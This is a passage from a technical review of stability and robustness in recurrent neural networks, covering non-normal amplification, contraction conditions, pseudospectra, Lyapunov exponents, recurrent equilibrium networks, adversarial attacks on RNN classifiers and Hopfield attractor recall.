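A network may benefit from such growth. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks that receive a brief pulse and must output its size after a fixed delay. When they mainly penalized large weights, the best network held the pulse in one slowly fading direction. When they mainly penalized activity, the best network passed the pulse along a chain of directions and amplified it on the way, so that activity stayed low for most of the delay. The amplifying networks were the most sensitive to random noise added to the state.

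Their equations give a different ranking for noise in the input. The readout in these networks has length 1, so the output after a pulse cannot exceed the size of the state. Low total activity therefore also limits how much input noise reaches the output. The network that holds the pulse in one direction also keeps the input noise, which accumulates throughout the delay. So the network most fragile to a disturbed state can be the less fragile one when only the input is noisy.

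### The price of a stretched norm

Contraction means that no gap can grow, but whether W contracts depends on the norm used to measure the gap. W doesn't contract in the ordinary norm, since it can stretch a vector by a factor of 10.08 in a single step. It does contract in the norm √(a² + s²b²) for any s above about 52.6. This norm weights b by a factor of s, so a perturbation of b counts as large from the start, and its later effect on a doesn't count as growth.

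A vector's stretched length is between one and s times its ordinary length, so the gap in the ordinary norm after t steps is at most sλ^t times its initial size. Here s corresponds to the constant κ in the definition by Tran and colleagues. The gain bound from the previous section still holds, with s as the input constant for perturbations of b.

| Stretch s | Contraction factor λ | Limit on the growth after 10 steps | Limit on the effect of a persistent perturbation |
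| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.987 | 53 | 4,700 |
| 100 | 0.951 | 61 | 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 369 | 10,500 |
| True value | – | 38.7 | 1,000 |

A larger stretch brings λ closer to 0.9 but makes the bound looser after conversion. A paper that reports a contraction factor of 0.905 for this network without also reporting the stretch of 1,000 would leave out most of what matters for robustness.

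Another common choice is to use the eigenvectors as coordinates. The bound on how much a perturbation can grow is then multiplied by the condition number of the eigenvector matrix, which measures how close the eigenvectors are to lining up. This number is about 200 in the variant with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (Ghosh, 2026), a study of training algorithms, notes that it goes to infinity as two eigenvectors merge. They have merged in W itself, which has only one eigenvector direction.

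In a tanh network, a spectral radius below 1 does not even guarantee that perturbations eventually decay. *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* (Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel, 2012) gives the example x_{t+1} = tanh(Wx_t) with W = [[0, 10], [−0.012, 1.1]], which has a spectral radius of 0.977. Small displacements from zero die out, such as a displacement of 0.05 in the second state value. After a displacement of 0.1, however, the state moves to a different resting state, near (0.999, 0.438). In the linear version of this network, the first value grows to ten times the second and then reduces the second. But tanh caps the first value at 1, so it cannot reduce the second enough to return the state to zero.

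Yildiz and colleagues also prove that a tanh network forgets its starting state under every input if each state value can be rescaled by its own constant factor so that W contracts. The rescaling cannot mix state values because tanh acts on each one separately. The condition holds for every triangular matrix with a spectral radius below 1, including the 0.9 example, so adding tanh to that example preserves its stability. Tanh also keeps the state between −1 and 1, so a perturbation of 1 cannot grow to 38.7, but a perturbation of 0.001 near zero still grows almost 39-fold.

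### Pseudospectra and the Kreiss bound

The eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix can also be very sensitive to small changes in its entries. In the 0.9 example, changing the zero in W to 0.001 moves one eigenvalue from 0.9 to 1, the edge of instability. For a normal matrix with the same eigenvalues, the same shift would require a change of norm 0.1.

The pseudospectrum describes this sensitivity. For a given ε, it is the set of all eigenvalues that W can have after a change of norm at most ε. Let ρ_ε be the size of the largest of them. The Kreiss constant K is the largest value of (ρ_ε − 1)/ε over all ε, so it compares how far an eigenvalue moves beyond 1 with the size of the weight change responsible. The Kreiss matrix theorem, in the form that Mitchell (2019) gives in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, relates K to the greatest amplification over any number of steps:

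K ≤ max_k ‖W^k‖ ≤ e·n·K

where n is the number of state values and e is about 2.718. In plain terms, if a small weight change can push an eigenvalue well past 1, then the unchanged network must amplify some displacement. In the example, changing the zero to 0.004 gives an eigenvalue of 1.1. The excess of 0.1 divided by 0.004 is 25, which is also very nearly the value of K. The theorem therefore places the peak between 25 and 136, and the true peak is 38.7. For a network with 100 state values, the upper limit is 272 times the lower one, so the theorem is more useful for showing that amplification exists than for ruling it out.

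Pseudospectra concern changes to the weights, but in linear networks they can also be used to measure the effect of persistent changes to the input. If a steady or oscillating perturbation z^t·v, with |z| = 1, enters the state directly, the state settles into the response z^t·(zI − W)^(−1)v. The largest possible amplification, over all z and v, is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest weight change that moves an eigenvalue to the edge of instability. In the example, a weight change of about 0.001 destabilizes the network, and a persistent perturbation grows about 1,000-fold.

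However, the relation assumes that the perturbation can reach every state value. If the input enters only through a, a persistent perturbation of 1 moves the state by just 10. The weights can still amplify perturbations as much as before, but an attacker can't use the input to perturb the state in the direction they amplify strongly.

### The experiment by Sengupta and Friston

Sengupta and Friston made an early attempt to apply these ideas to trained networks in *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?* (2018). They trained simple recurrent networks and two gated types, the LSTM and the GRU, whose learned gates control how much of the old state to keep. The tasks were adding two numbers, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and recognizing handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. The gated networks reached over 99.8% accuracy on addition and about 84% to 86% on the reviews. On the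 digits, the LSTM failed to train and the GRU reached only about 20%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Sengupta and Friston then computed the Henrici number of each recurrent weight matrix, ‖WWᵀ − WᵀW‖/‖W²‖, which is zero for a normal matrix. The values ranged from 1.6 to 2.3 for the simple network on addition, from 1.3 to 5 for the LSTM, and up to 6 for the GRU on digits. Training had produced non-normal matrices, some of which also had eigenvalues larger than 1. After they rescaled the matrices to bring the eigenvalues below 1, plots of the pseudospectra suggested that small weight changes could still shift the eigenvalues considerably. They concluded that normalizing the spectrum gives stable but "highly nonrobust" networks, and that stability and robustness need separate treatment.

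The conclusion is right as a general warning, as the 0.9 example shows, but the experiment provides little support for it. Sengupta and Friston changed the weights but not the inputs, and they did not measure accuracy under noise or attack. Their analysis also leaves out the input weights and the readout, so it cannot show whether an input can excite the fragile directions or whether doing so would change the output.

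The Henrici number also doesn't determine whether a network amplifies perturbations, because it ignores the overall scale of the matrix. The 0.9 example has a Henrici number of about 5.5, close to the highest reported values. Dividing all the matrix's entries by 100 leaves that number unchanged but lowers the norm to about 0.1, so a network with the scaled matrix does not amplify perturbations.

Sengupta and Friston describe their rescaling step as finding the dominant eigenvalue, but their algorithm multiplies a random vector by Wᵀ and then by W, and appears to divide the matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, which is its norm. If the estimate were exact, the rescaled matrix would have norm 1, so no displacement could grow over any number of steps and the Kreiss constant would be 1. Dividing by the largest eigenvalue does not rule out growth. In the 0.9 example, it gives [[1,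 11.1], [0, 1]], under which a displacement of *b* makes *a* grow forever.

The experiments used a single pass of the algorithm, which can only underestimate the largest singular value. For large random matrices, this value is about twice the spectral radius (Wainrib and Galtier, 2014, *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent*). One pass from a random start gives about 1.4 times the spectral radius, so the rescaled matrix could still stretch some vectors by a factor of about 1.4 per step. Trained matrices may differ, but the underestimate could have left some amplification in place.

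But Sengupta and Friston also report that further passes hardly changed their plots, and the estimate should become nearly exact with enough passes. The scale of the plots may explain what they saw. If we divide a matrix by 5, a weight change of 0.01 has the same relative effect that a change of 0.05 had before. The pseudospectrum for a fixed ε therefore looks wider, even though the network has become less prone to amplification.

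### Lyapunov exponents as a measure of sensitivity

Eigenvalues describe one fixed matrix, but in a nonlinear network the matrix of derivatives changes with the state and the input. Lyapunov exponents extend the idea to a whole trajectory. If δ_t is a tiny displacement after t steps, the largest exponent is the long-run average growth rate

Λ = lim (1/T) ln(‖δ_T‖/‖δ_0‖) as T → ∞

for a typical starting direction. A negative Λ means that nearby trajectories converge on average, and a positive one that they separate exponentially. When the state also stays bounded, a positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos.

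Λ is a long-run average, so it can be negative even when a perturbation grows at first. In the 0.9 example, Λ is ln 0.9, or about −0.105, but after a perturbation of b, the average growth rate is +0.37 per step over the first 10 steps and −0.035 over the first 100. A classifier that reads its state after 10 steps is affected by the growth over those steps, not by the limit, so a finite-time exponent is more relevant.

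*Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) computes exponents for recurrent networks by following tiny displacements through the derivatives at each step. It discards a warm-up period and averages the result over several random input sequences. The displaced trajectories receive the same input as the original, so the exponent, like the contraction factor, leaves out the input weights.

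The image classifiers that Kent studied do not have this gap, because their starting state is the image. Kent's main measure, the susceptibility ratio, is the average amplification under attack. For a network with L layers and a growth rate of Λ per layer, the ratio is e^(ΛL).

Among Kent's trained networks, those with higher ratios were less accurate under attack, with a correlation of −0.91 at one attack size. The ratio and the accuracy both depend on how the networks respond to attacks, so the correlation doesn't show that an exponent measured without an attack would predict robustness. The ratio also can't guarantee robustness, because it is an average over attacks that may have missed worse perturbations. Kent acknowledges that dividing the distance to the decision boundary by this ratio overestimates the certified radius.

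The ratio was much larger in trained networks. In small convolutional networks with random weights and random inputs, it rose from below 1 with two layers to about 100 with 32. In trained networks given photographs of food, it rose proportionally less, from about 600 with two layers to about 3,000 with 32. The inputs also differed, so training may not account for the whole difference.

These ratios also depend on the choice of distance. Kent divides the squared length of each vector by its number of entries, and an image has many more entries than the list of class scores. If the images had 224 × 224 pixels in three colors, the 747-fold growth in the 18-layer ResNet would be about 19-fold in ordinary Euclidean distance, and the exponent would fall from 0.37 per layer to about 0.16. Dividing by the number of entries does not affect ratios between states of a recurrent network, because every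 state has the same number of entries.

In trained networks, the average growth rate can differ greatly from the growth in the worst single step. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to solve Sudoku puzzles by applying the same update repeatedly while the puzzle stayed fixed. One term in the training objective penalized movement of the state at the last step. With this term, the finite-time exponent was −0.06 and the state settled. Without it, the exponent was +0.10, the state drifted, and accuracy on harder puzzles fell from 34% to 3%. The largest singular value of one update was about 5.6 in both cases, so even the network that settled could stretch some displacement about 5.6-fold in a single step. The experiments did not perturb the puzzles, so they tested convergence and not robustness to a changed input.

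### Stability with and without input

Input can stabilize a network that is chaotic without it. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed this in a model of 1,000 neurons with strong random connections. They gave each neuron a sine wave with the same frequency but a random phase. At 4 cycles per second, a wave of amplitude 0.04 produced a regular rhythm on top of the chaos. At amplitude 0.2, the chaos disappeared and the whole network followed the input's rhythm.

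The required strength depended on the frequency. An amplitude of 0.2 eliminated the chaos only between about 3 and 7 cycles per second, and at 20 cycles per second, an amplitude of 0.44 was needed. So changing the input can move a network into or out of chaos without changing its weights. Input must also reach enough neurons. Takasu and Aoyagi (2023), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, found that even very strong input does not suppress the chaos if the fraction of neurons receiving it is below a critical value.

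A one-number network shows why input can have this effect. The update tanh(2x_t) from the first section has two attracting resting states and pushes states near zero apart. Yildiz and colleagues add a constant input of 1, and every trajectory of the new update, tanh(2x_t + 1), converges to a single resting state near 0.995. The input pushes the state into the flat part of the tanh curve, where the slope of the update is about 0.02, compared with 2 at zero without the input.

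Input can also create instability in this example. If the 1 is a fixed bias inside the network instead of an input, the network is stable when it receives no input. A constant input of −1 then cancels the bias and restores both resting states and the instability between them. Wainrib and Galtier prove that input can only add stability in their model of very large networks, but they assume random weights and no such bias. A trained network need not satisfy either assumption.

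Very small inputs can change the number of stable responses a network has. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the update tanh(1.01x_t + u_t), which without input has attracting resting states near 0.17 and −0.17. If the inputs stay below about 0.0007 in size, the network keeps two stable responses, and its starting state determines which one it follows. With random inputs of up to 0.01, it has only one, which switches between the neighborhoods of the two resting states.

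An attacker could exploit this. If the state rests near 0.17 and the attacker shifts every input by −0.001, the positive resting state disappears, and the state reaches about −0.2 after several hundred steps. A readout that depends on the sign of the state then gives the opposite answer. A Lyapunov exponent measured at the original resting state would have been negative, at about −0.02, because it describes the network's response to the original input, not the attacker's.

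## Recurrent networks constrained to contract

A network that contracts before training may not contract afterward, because training changes its weights. For the network tanh(Wx_t + Uu_t), the easiest remedy is to keep ‖W‖, the norm of W, below 1. After each training step, the program computes ‖W‖ and, if it exceeds a limit such as 0.95, multiplies W by 0.95/‖W‖. The network then contracts with a factor of at most 0.95 on every input. According to *RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021), Jaeger published the condition ‖W‖ < 1 in 2001, and Miller and Hardt rediscovered it in 2018.

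The rule takes little compute, but it excludes many networks that do contract. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, use the matrix W = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0]] as an example of a stable linear system. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0, but its norm is about 2.06, so the rule would cut all its weights by more than half. In the weighted norm √(a² + 100b²), where a and b are the two state values, the gap between two trajectories shrinks to at most 0.54 times its size at each step. In the ordinary norm, the gap after t steps is therefore at most 10 × 0.54^t times its initial size.

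The general version of this test is to find a diagonal matrix P with positive entries such that vᵀ(WᵀPW − P)v is negative for every nonzero v. The entries of P weight the squared gap in each state value, and the weighted total must shrink at every step. This condition is equivalent to the rescaling condition of Yildiz and colleagues. Kozachkov and colleagues prove that it also guarantees contraction in continuous time.

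Even this test is stricter than necessary, because it treats tanh as if its slope could be anything from −1 to 1. The slopes of tanh and of most other common activation functions lie between 0 and 1. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, derive conditions that use this fact and show that they admit more weight matrices. A one-number network in continuous time, dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx + u), shows the difference. The slope of its right-hand side is −1 + ws, where s is the slope of tanh. If s could be −1, contraction would require w to lie between −1 and 1. Since s is never negative, any w below 1 will do, even −5. (The discrete-time update tanh(−5x_t + u_t) does not contract, because it can overshoot by a factor of five in a single step.)

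A nonlinear system can be unstable even if the eigenvalues of its Jacobian always have negative real parts, because the directions in which the system stretches and shrinks can change along the trajectory. Kozachkov and colleagues point out that some earlier work, including Haber and Ruthotto's, used this simpler eigenvalue condition as a test for stability.

Other norms reduce the computation needed for the check. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, measure distance by the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, or by the largest of them. They prove that a differential equation never increases these distances if and only if its right-hand side has the form −cx + φ(x), where φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most c. A program can therefore train φ without constraints and set c to its Lipschitz bound. Checking the bound takes about as much computation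 as running the network once. However, this form restricts the network's behavior. A two-dimensional linear system fits it, even after reweighting, only if the system decays faster than it oscillates. This excludes a slowly damped oscillation with eigenvalues −0.1 ± i, even though it contracts in the Euclidean norm. Kuang and Lin fitted small systems to trajectory data and did not test them with perturbed inputs.

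### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, built a more flexible family of contracting networks, known as RENs. A REN combines a linear system with a layer of nonlinear units:

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + B₁w_t + B₂u_t + b_x

w_t = σ(D₁₁w_t + C₁x_t + D₁₂u_t + b_v)

y_t = C₂x_t + D₂₁w_t + D₂₂u_t + b_y

Here w_t holds the outputs of the nonlinear units, σ is a function such as tanh, and the other letters are weights. Because w_t appears on both sides of the second equation, the network must solve for it at every step, as a deep equilibrium model does. Unlike such a model, a REN carries a state and receives a new input at each step. With a suitable D₁₁, the inner layer can reproduce any ordinary multilayer network.

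The proof of contraction can be followed in a one-number example, x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t − tanh(x_t) + u_t. Let d be the gap between two states and e the gap between their tanh values. Since the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, e has the same sign as d and is no larger, so e(d − e) ≥ 0. The square of the next gap is

(0.9d − e)² = 0.81d² − 1.8e(d − e) − 0.8e²

The last two terms are never positive, so the next gap is at most 0.9d. Adding the sizes of the two slopes would give a cruder bound of (0.9 + 1)d = 1.9d, which does not show the contraction.

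For a full network, the program needs a matrix P, which defines the distance between states, and a diagonal matrix Λ, which gives each nonlinear unit a positive weight like the 1.8 above. They must satisfy

ΔxᵀPΔx at step t+1 − ΔxᵀPΔx at step t + 2ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw) < 0

for all nonzero gaps, where Δv = C₁Δx + D₁₁Δw is the gap in what the nonlinear units receive. The slope limit makes the third term nonnegative, so the distance between states must fall. Mathematicians call this a linear matrix inequality when the unknowns enter it linearly, and efficient programs exist for solving such inequalities.

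During training, however, the network's weights are also unknown, and they multiply P and Λ, so the inequality is no longer linear in the unknowns. The set of stable weights is also not convex. Manchester and colleagues show that the matrices [[0.5, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0.5]] are both stable, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25 and is unstable. Gradient descent could therefore leave the stable set while moving from one to the other. Earlier methods rewrote the problem to make the inequality linear in all the unknowns, then enforced it throughout training. *React to Surprises* (2025) explains that this required special optimization methods and limited the size of the networks.

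### Training without constraints

With a direct parameterization, the program trains unrestricted numbers and uses them to compute weights that always satisfy the inequality, so it doesn't have to enforce the inequality separately.

In the linear network x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t, the only requirement is that a lies between −1 and 1. Take any 2 × 2 matrix X, compute H = XᵀX + εI for a tiny positive ε, and set

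a = H₂₁ / (½(H₁₁ + H₂₂))

A matrix of the form XᵀX + εI is positive definite, so |H₂₁| is less than √(H₁₁H₂₂). This is the geometric mean of H₁₁ and H₂₂, which can't exceed their average, so |a| is below 1. For example, a is about 0.93 when X = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], and about 0.15 if a training step changes the 4 to 40. Every value of a between −1 and 1 corresponds to some X, so the method excludes no stable network of this kind.

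Revay and colleagues do the same with a larger X, which has 2n + q rows and columns for n state values and q nonlinear units. They split H into blocks and compute A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁ from them. Standard gradient descent can then change X without constraints, and the network remains contracting after every update.

### Contracting networks and networks with a limited gain

The input weights B₂ and D₁₂ and the readout weights do not appear in the contraction inequality, so training can make them arbitrarily large. Revay and colleagues prove that every contracting REN has a finite Lipschitz constant from input sequence to output sequence, but contraction does not limit the size of that constant. The update 0.5x_t + 1000u_t has the same problem.

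They therefore built a second version with a gain limit γ that the designer chooses. For these networks, the change in squared distance between states must satisfy

ΔxᵀPΔx at step t+1 − ΔxᵀPΔx at step t ≤ γ‖Δu_t‖² − ‖Δy_t‖²/γ

Summing this over all steps cancels the intermediate distances. If both runs start from the same state, only the final distance remains on the left-hand side. That distance can't be negative, so the overall size of the output change is at most γ times that of the input change. This version also has a direct parameterization.

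Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that certifying robustness requires only one run of a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound γ. If a classifier's top score leads every rival by m, no perturbation with an overall norm below m/(√2·γ) can change the label. For m = 1 and γ = 10, this radius is about 0.07. The radius applies to the whole sequence, so a perturbation spread evenly over 784 steps is covered only if it changes each step by less than about 0.0025.

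### What the gain limit cost in accuracy

Revay and colleagues tested both versions on data from an F-16 fighter jet on the ground. A shaker on the wing made the aircraft vibrate, and the networks had to predict the readings of three accelerometers. The comparison networks, a standard recurrent network and an LSTM, had about as many parameters as the RENs, roughly 118,000.

For each network, gradient ascent adjusted two input sequences to maximize the ratio of output change to input change, so the perturbations were adversarial and specific to that network. The search may have missed worse perturbations, but the guarantee covers those too for the networks with a gain limit. The table gives the results for the version of the REN whose nonlinear units can be computed one after another. The error is relative to the size of the true signal.

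| Gain limit γ | Largest gain found | Error without perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (contracting only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |

In an example with a small adversarial perturbation, the standard network and the LSTM had gains of 980 and 290. The contracting REN was three to ten times less sensitive than these networks and predicted slightly better than the LSTM. Limiting the gain as well reduced sensitivity by up to another factor of ten but nearly doubled the error. At the tightest limits, the largest gain found by the search was within about 12% of the guaranteed bound, so the bound is not much looser than necessary.

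This is the clearest evidence here that the two constraints have different effects. The results separate those effects only approximately, because Revay and colleagues did not train a REN without the contraction constraint, so some of the first reduction may come from the architecture. They also measured sensitivity, not prediction error under attack, so it is unclear how large a perturbation must be before the network with 30% error predicts better than the one with 16.2%.

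On a second task, predicting the output of a noisy electronic circuit, the RENs typically had about 1% of the standard network's sensitivity.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Two other well-known designs have weaker guarantees but faced attacks on classification. Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, add a linear term to a continuous-time network:

dx/dt = Ax + tanh(Wx + Uu + b)

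The network contracts if the linear term pulls states together faster than W can push them apart. Precisely, every eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2 must be below −‖W‖. To help with this, Erichson and colleagues build A from a trained matrix M:

A = (1 − β)(M + Mᵀ) + β(M − Mᵀ) − ηI

M − Mᵀ only rotates states, M + Mᵀ stretches or shrinks them, and the last term pulls them toward zero. The designer chooses β and η. W has the same form but uses a second matrix.

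Despite its name, this design does not limit the gain from input to output, because "Lipschitz" refers only to the tanh function and U is unconstrained. It also does not enforce contraction, since Erichson and colleagues acknowledge that training can move the weights out of the stable region. In experiments on the role of each component, they set η to 0.001. This value alone guarantees contraction only if ‖W‖ is below 0.001, so for any larger ‖W‖ the guarantee would also depend on the trained matrix M.

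They tested the network on MNIST handwritten digits, fed in as 98 steps of eight pixels. They compared it with a continuous-time network without the linear term and with the antisymmetric RNN, which uses an almost purely rotating W to keep trajectories from separating. Besides PGD, they used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and moves the input toward it. Both attacks had full access to each network.

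| Accuracy under attack | PGD | DeepFool, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz RNN | 93.0% | 89.2% | 54.1% |
| Antisymmetric RNN | 84.7% | 83.4% | 44.3% |
| Without linear term | 88.5% | 69.6% | 44.5% |

The Lipschitz RNN did best throughout, but the antisymmetric RNN, also designed for stability, did worse under PGD than the network not designed for it. The PGD attack was mild, with seven steps of size 0.01. The Lipschitz RNN also reached a flatter minimum of the loss, with less than half the peak curvature of the network without the linear term. The experiment does not separate the effect of this flatter minimum from the effect of stability.

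Lim and colleagues compared their Noisy RNN with a noise-free baseline, the Lipschitz RNN. The two have the same equations, but the Noisy RNN has random noise added to its state during training. All networks had 128 state values and took in MNIST digits one pixel at a time over 784 steps. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the loss. The figures are averages over ten training runs, and those for the Noisy RNN come from the version trained with more noise.

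| Accuracy | Clean | Attack, 0.05 | Attack, 0.15 | Random noise, 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antisymmetric RNN | 97.5% | 24.7% | 10.2% | 17.0% |
| Exponential RNN | 96.7% | 59.3% | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| Lipschitz RNN | 99.2% | 85.7% | 37.1% | 47.1% |
| Noisy RNN | 99.1% | 95.5% | 70.6% | 73.5% |

Adding noise during training nearly doubled accuracy under the strongest attack and hardly reduced accuracy on clean images. The exponential RNN has an orthogonal recurrent matrix, whose norm is exactly 1. Its poor performance under attack is consistent with the earlier bound for λ = 1, which grows with sequence length.

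Lim and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the classification margin. It has the same form as the certified radius derived earlier, except that the sum of the amplifications from each step to the last replaces 1/(1 − λ). Stable dynamics reduce this sum, but not the effect of the input weights or the readout. The penalty created by the noise depends only indirectly on the input weights, so the method does not replace a limit on the gain.

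Because the attack takes only one step, it can miss perturbations that an iterative attack would find. Neither study reports a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking could account for part of the improvement in both.

### Accuracy of contracting assemblies

Kozachkov and colleagues asked whether contraction has to reduce accuracy on long sequences. They connected many small contracting networks into one large one. Suppose network i sends signals to network j through a matrix L_ji. If the return connection is L_ij = −L_jiᵀ, each network removes whatever the other adds to the total squared gap, so the large network contracts if its parts do. They extended this rule to parts that contract under different weighted norms and wrote it in a form that lets gradient descent train the connections without separately enforcing the rule.

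In the more accurate of the two designs, each part had 32 units and fixed random weights, about 97% of them zero. Training changed only the input weights, the readout and the connections between the parts. The networks read images one pixel at a time, either MNIST digits with the pixels in a fixed shuffled order or small color photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Best accuracy | Shuffled MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Parameters |
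| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 92.7% | 59.7% | 68,000 |
| Lipschitz RNN | 96.3% | 64.2% | 134,000 |
| Contracting assembly | 96.9% | 65.7% | 130,000 |
| S4 (a state space model) | 98.7% | 91.1% | 7.9 million |

The contracting assembly beat the LSTM, though it had about twice as many parameters. S4 was far more accurate on CIFAR-10, but it had 60 times as many parameters, so the gap does not measure how much contraction reduces accuracy. A control experiment is more informative. Removing the constraint on the connections lowered accuracy on shuffled MNIST from 96.7% to 47.0%, so in this case the constraint made training more successful.

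How a designer enforces contraction also affects accuracy. In the second design, Kozachkov and colleagues trained the weights inside each part and used the diagonal weighted-norm condition to keep the part contracting. In their early experiments, this design never reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about ten points below the design with fixed sparse weights.

These results show that a contracting network can be accurate, but they are not evidence of robustness, because the tests used unperturbed images and nothing limited the size of the input weights.

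### Newer designs

Since 2025, work on these networks has focused on speed and new uses. RENs are slow because they have to solve for w_t at every step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces the inner equilibrium layer with an ordinary deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The whole system contracts if the linear part's gain around the loop is below 1, because any disturbance then shrinks each time it passes through both parts.

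This condition is less restrictive than it looks, because the same update can be divided into linear and nonlinear parts in more than one way. In the earlier example, x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t − tanh(x_t) + u_t, the linear part 0.9x_t has a gain of 10, so the network fails the test even though it contracts. The same update can be written as 0.4x_t − r(x_t) + u_t, where r(x) = tanh(x) − 0.5x has a slope between −0.5 and 0.5. The linear part then has a gain of about 1.67, and the product of the two gains is 0.83, so the network passes. Training can find such a division because it adjusts both parts together.

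Across five tasks, the new networks ran 14.5 to 45.7 times as fast as RENs of similar size. They matched the RENs on most tasks, were slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 and on the F-16 data, and did better at estimating the hidden state of a simulated chemical reaction. Barbara and colleagues also derive a version with a gain limit. It omits the direct linear path from input to output, which may reduce accuracy when the limit is tight. The experiments compared only the contracting versions and did not test robustness to input perturbations. The speedup makes larger tests of robustness practical.

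Control engineers use the same guarantees to keep feedback systems stable. *React to Surprises* uses contracting RENs inside feedback controllers so that every controller training can produce keeps the system stable. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies RENs to fast flight, where the gain limit helps keep the aircraft stable when it differs from the model used in training. The disturbance in that case comes from model error rather than from an attacker choosing the worst input.

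*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) sets a lower limit on the network's gain as well as an upper one, so outputs must differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between their inputs. This prevents the network from erasing useful distinctions, but it preserves an attacker's changes too. The inverse network, which recovers the input from the output, also contracts.

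## Attractors and learned trajectories that absorb noise

A contracting network gradually loses all trace of its starting state, so it cannot hold a choice between two answers long after the input has ended. A network with several attractors can hold one, because states in the same basin of attraction converge while states in different basins end up apart. The starting-state network x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t from the first section lacked this selectivity because it shrank the perturbation and the gap between the classes by the same factor.

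### Recall in a Hopfield network

The classic example comes from Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, which describes a memory that can restore a damaged pattern. In the notation now common, each of N units has a state s_i of +1 or −1. To store p patterns ξ¹, …, ξᵖ, set the weight between units i and j to

J_ij = (1/N) Σ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ, summed over μ = 1, …, p

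and give no unit a connection to itself. Two units that agree in most patterns get a positive weight, and two that usually differ get a negative one.

For recall, start the network at the damaged pattern and update one unit at a time, in random order. Compute the unit's field, h_i = Σ J_ij s_j, and set s_i to the sign of h_i, or leave it alone if h_i is zero. The proof that this process stops uses an energy function:

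E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j, summed over all i ≠ j

When unit i flips, only the terms of E that contain s_i change. Because J_ij = J_ji, the flip changes E by 2s_ih_i, where s_i is the unit's value before the flip. A unit flips only if s_i and h_i have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy. The network has finitely many states, so it must eventually reach one where no unit flips. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, notes that the proof requires symmetric weights and updating one unit at a time. If all units update together, the network can alternate between two states forever.

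Suppose a network of five units stores the single pattern (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1) and starts with the first two units wrong. The field on the first unit is 0.4, so it flips to +1 and the energy falls from 0.4 to −0.4. The field on the second is then 0.8, so it flips too, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −2. If the third unit also starts wrong, the network instead settles at the pattern with every sign reversed, (−1, −1, −1, +1, +1), which is also an attractor. This one-unit change in the starting state changes all five units of the final state.

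When many patterns are stored in a network, they interfere with one another. With p patterns and N units, the field on each unit is a signal of size m in the correct direction plus interference from the other patterns. Here m is the overlap between the network's state and the target pattern, which is the share of correct units minus the share of wrong ones. For random patterns, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(p/N).

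Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in a network of 400 units and flipped 28% of the units in one pattern, which reduced m, the overlap with the stored pattern, to 0.44. The interference from the other patterns had a standard deviation of about 0.21, so only about 2% of the units initially had a field of the wrong sign. As the other units switched to their correct values, m grew and strengthened the signal, and the network recovered the pattern exactly.

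Hopfield also tested a smaller network, with 30 units and five random patterns. It reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time when at most five units were wrong, and about 20% of the time, twice the chance rate, when 12 were wrong. Some attractors match no stored pattern, and about 10% of runs from random starting states ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Recall broke down when the number of patterns exceeded about 0.15N in a network of N units. Later theory put the limit for large networks and random patterns at about 0.138N.

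### Trajectories as moving attractors

An attractor can also be a path that the state follows over time. Laje and Buonomano (2013) trained such paths into a network of 800 units with strong random connections. Before training, the network was chaotic, so two runs from slightly different states soon diverged. Laje and Buonomano started the network with a 50-millisecond input pulse, recorded the resulting noise-free trajectory, and trained the recurrent weights to reproduce it. Since the network could already produce this trajectory, training mainly had to make nearby trajectories converge to it.

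In one test, two output units gave the coordinates of a pen. One input pulse made the network write "chaos" and another made it write "neuron". About 300 milliseconds into the word, a 10-millisecond pulse through a separate input pushed the network's state off its path. The writing became distorted, then recovered over a few hundred milliseconds as the state returned to the path. A classifier that read the state during that time could still have made an error.

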